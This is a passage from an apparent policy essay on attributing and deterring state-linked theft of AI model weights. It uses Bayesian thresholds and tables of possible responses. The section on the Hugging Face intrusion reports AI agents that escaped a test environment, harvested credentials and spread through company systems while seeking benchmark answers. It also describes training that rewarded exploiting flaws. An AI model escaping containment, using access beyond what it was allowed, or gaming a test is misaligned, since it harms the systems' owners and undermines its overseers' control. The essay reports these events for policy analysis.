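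In an example from Baliga and colleagues, a defender may see a middling signal, which is equally likely whether or not there has been an attack, or a strong one, which is three times as likely after an attack. A defender that decides case by case retaliates half the time after either signal, which deters nobody. A defender that commits in advance to retaliating three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the middling one deters attackers who have little to gain. Ignoring the middling signal doesn't weaken deterrence, because an attacker can't make that signal less likely by holding back.

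Punishing on weak evidence also becomes riskier as deterrence improves. With fewer real attacks, a larger share of the remaining alarms are false.

Waiting for perfect evidence is also risky because it can encourage attacks. In another example, the United States learns that only North Korean hackers use a certain snippet of code. Finding the snippet in an attack identifies North Korea as the attacker, but it is often missing, and American officials now hesitate to retaliate without it. As a result, the probability that North Korea attacks rises from 25% to 33%. If a government came to expect an i-Soon-style leak or a payment record before it punished anyone, a sponsor that avoided leaving such evidence would similarly feel safer.

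The three explain their advice more plainly in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), which opens with a theft of fighter jet plans that seems to lead back to China, though this isn't certain. They recommend retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. The model leaves out much that matters here, including gangs, brokers and recipients, and it assumes that attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is. Its results show the direction of the incentives but don't estimate how many thefts a policy would prevent.

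### How sure a government needs to be

In a hypothetical case, the victim's government puts the chance that Country D ordered a theft at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before looking at the evidence. Investigators then find evidence that is six times as likely to turn up if Country D ordered the theft as if it didn't. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%.

Suppose that wrongly imposing severe sanctions on Country D would do 3 units of damage, and wrongly sparing it would do 1. If the probability that Country D is guilty is 60%, the expected damage is 1.2 from sanctions (0.4 × 3) and 0.6 from doing nothing (0.6 × 1). Severe sanctions are therefore not justified, even though Country D is probably guilty. They become worthwhile only when the probability exceeds 75%, the point at which the expected damage from each choice is equal (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1).

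A step that the government can reverse has a lower threshold. Suppose that suspending Country D's licences for AI chips would bring a benefit of 0.4 if the country is guilty and do harm of 0.2 if it is innocent. The harm is small partly because the government could restore the licences. The threshold is then 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%, so a 60% probability of guilt is well above what the suspension requires.

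The table keeps everything the same except the initial estimate.

| Initial estimate that Country D ordered the theft | Estimate after the evidence | Suspend licences (above 33%)? | Severe sanctions (above 75%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | No | No |
| 10% | 40% | Yes | No |
| 20% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 40% | 80% | Yes | Yes |

The same evidence can thus justify no response, a suspension or severe sanctions, depending on how likely officials already thought the state's involvement was. They should write down that estimate before a theft, when they have less reason to adjust it. Canfil's earlier article, *Honing Cyber Attribution*, suggests working out in advance when an attack would be worthwhile for a state. It also warns against treating sophistication as a sign of a state's own hackers, because a state may have helped or hired an outside group. For model theft, officials might start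 by identifying which states have the chips to run the model but lack a comparable model of their own.

Officials can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds that Country D is guilty start at 1 to 4, and an intelligence agency and a security firm each present evidence that is six times as likely if Country D is guilty. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 36 to 4, a probability of 90%. If both rely on the same server log, the evidence counts only once and the probability is 60%. Planted evidence can also lead officials to overestimate the probability of guilt. If the real thieves often leave clues pointing to Country D, so that a single piece of evidence is only three times as likely when Country D is guilty, the probability drops to 43%.

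Baliga and colleagues point out that adding a milder form of retaliation, such as a reversible step, can weaken deterrence, because a government that is fairly sure may choose it over something harsher. With the invented figures, if the government can choose only one measure, the suspension is the better choice until the probability reaches about 82%, so a government that would have imposed severe sanctions at 80% now imposes a suspension. At 60% the suspension doesn't weaken deterrence, because the government would otherwise have done nothing. A government can limit the problem by deciding beforehand what evidence would turn a suspension into full sanctions.

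### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A calculation like this can go badly wrong if the real culprit isn't among the suspects. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread to several internal clusters of machines over a weekend, carrying out many thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police. It didn't know which AI model had driven the attack, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

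A government reading that report could reasonably have suspected an intelligence service or a well-equipped gang. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent had escaped from a closed environment during a security test. It was looking in Hugging Face's data for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability.

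OpenAI apparently didn't know either. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI staff first saw signs of the escape on the weekend of 18–19 July. If a government had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether it was behind the attack, OpenAI could have denied it in good faith and been wrong.

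Overlooking a possible explanation can substantially change the result of the invented calculation. Suppose the government had failed to consider an accident by another AI developer, which had an initial probability of 10% and would have left the same evidence as a theft by Country D. Including that possibility lowers the probability that Country D ordered the theft from 60% to 48% (1.2 ÷ 2.5), although investigators have found nothing new.

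A state can now also claim that its AI agent acted alone. OpenAI's agents have done this, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A laboratory in Country D might say that an agent copied a competitor's weights while trying to complete a research task, and the victim's government couldn't dismiss the claim as absurd.

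It could ask for the kind of evidence that made OpenAI's account believable. OpenAI came forward within days of noticing, helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack in detail, and could explain what its agents had been trying to do. According to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent. Country D's laboratory should be able to produce the agent's instructions, its logs and a record of where the files went.

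Even if the excuse is true, it explains only the copying. Somebody at the laboratory still had to decide to keep the weights, run them and train them further. A laboratory can also be to blame for a real accident. Axios reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws. A state that wanted deniability could deliberately train agents this way, give them a vague task and leave them unsupervised.

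### Responses that survive a mistake

A government can limit the harm from a mistake by choosing measures that it could still defend if its finding proved wrong. If it relies on reports from Google, Microsoft or Recorded Future, it should also word its finding as carefully as their analysts do. Chatham House (2026) notes that these analysts classify possible proxies by visible signs of alignment, such as the choice and timing of targets, and avoid claiming that a state commands a group unless the evidence is overwhelming.

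The table starts from what the government currently believes about the theft.

| Current finding | What the government can do now | Why this holds up if the finding is wrong | What should wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals only | Seize servers and copies, prepare sealed charges, freeze payments | The thieves still committed the crime if a state hired them | A public statement that no state was involved |
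| The host state tolerated the gang | Send a request naming the server and a deadline, then suspend voluntary cooperation if the host ignores it | A host that knew nothing learns what it needs to act | An accusation that the host helped the gang |
| A state supported the gang | Sanction the people or firms shown to have given money or passwords, and challenge their government privately | The sanctions rest on what those people did, whoever chose the target | A claim that the state ordered the theft |
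| A state directed the theft | Suspend chip licences for the laboratories likely to benefit, with a date for review | The government can restore the licences, though not the lost time | Countermeasures and severe sanctions on the whole economy |
| A state only received the model | Give formal notice that the model is stolen, demand that the laboratory stop using it, and restrict its chip supply | A laboratory that runs a stolen model has earned this even if its government also ordered the theft | Charges that require proof of what the buyer knew |

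The steps in the first row should go ahead whatever the government believes about a state's role. They are also the most likely to produce better evidence, because a seized server may show who asked for the model. Chatham House's *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026) recommends a similar hierarchy, in which governments first reduce the proxies' capacity to act and then use other measures to add and sustain pressure.

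Some of the entries carry risks that aren't obvious. Suspending chip licences can cause an innocent laboratory to lose contracts that it won't get back, and the officials who imposed the suspension may be reluctant to admit a mistake. A review date helps only if someone else examines the evidence. A formal notice may lead a suspected recipient to hide the model, so investigators should first copy whatever they can reach. It is also possible that the suspected laboratory never had the model, so the restrictions should depend on a strong provenance match or reliable intelligence, not on a sudden improvement in the laboratory's products.

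Countermeasures have to come last, because the law doesn't excuse even a reasonable mistake about who was responsible. A government under pressure to look firm would do better to suspend a licence within a week than to spend months arguing for countermeasures its lawyers can't support.

### Whether to announce a policy in advance

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important of its proposals for protecting AI systems. The strategy would set clear government policies to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The ranking came from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 people from industry, government and research, so it reflects the views of a small group of specialists and doesn't show whether the strategy would work. The same group ranked a shared library of security tools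 and guidance first for cost-effectiveness, and the deterrence strategy didn't make the top six on that list.

Threatening to punish only states whose own hackers steal models would encourage states to use gangs and brokers instead. The government could remove this incentive by announcing that it will hold sponsors and recipients responsible for what their intermediaries do. The Bush Doctrine is a precedent. Under it, the United States said it would hold states responsible for armed groups on their territory, partly to stop states from hiding behind such groups.

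The best argument for announcing a policy comes from the imperfect-attribution model, in which every attacker attacks less if the defender can commit to a response in advance. After a theft, a government may decide that punishment is no longer worth the trouble, since the AI model is already gone. A sponsor that expects this will not fear a vague threat. A published commitment makes it more embarrassing for the government to back down. Buyers who know the penalty may also offer less for a stolen model or refuse it.

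But a commitment to punish every suspected sponsor would repeat the mistake in Clarke and Knake's proposal. It would also give anyone who wanted Country D punished a reason to plant evidence against it. It could force a public confrontation when a private settlement was possible, giving up the room for manoeuvre that Carson found had been so useful in Korea. A government that announced a penalty and then failed to impose it might be worse off than if it had promised nothing.

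These objections apply mostly to promises about weak evidence. A government could commit to severe penalties when it has strong evidence that a state ordered a theft, and keep its discretion in other cases. It could say what kinds of evidence count, such as payments or orders that predate the break-in, without publishing an exact threshold that sponsors could try to stay below.

The penalty for ordering the theft of a model should be clearly higher than the penalty for buying a stolen one. If the two were equal, a state that had already decided to get the model would have no reason to buy a stolen copy rather than order a theft. The policy could also promise lighter treatment to a laboratory that reports a suspicious offer, or that discovers it has a stolen model, stops using it and identifies the seller. A laboratory whose agent had copied the files by accident would then have a reason to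 say so early, and one that waited until investigators found the model would have a harder time explaining the delay.
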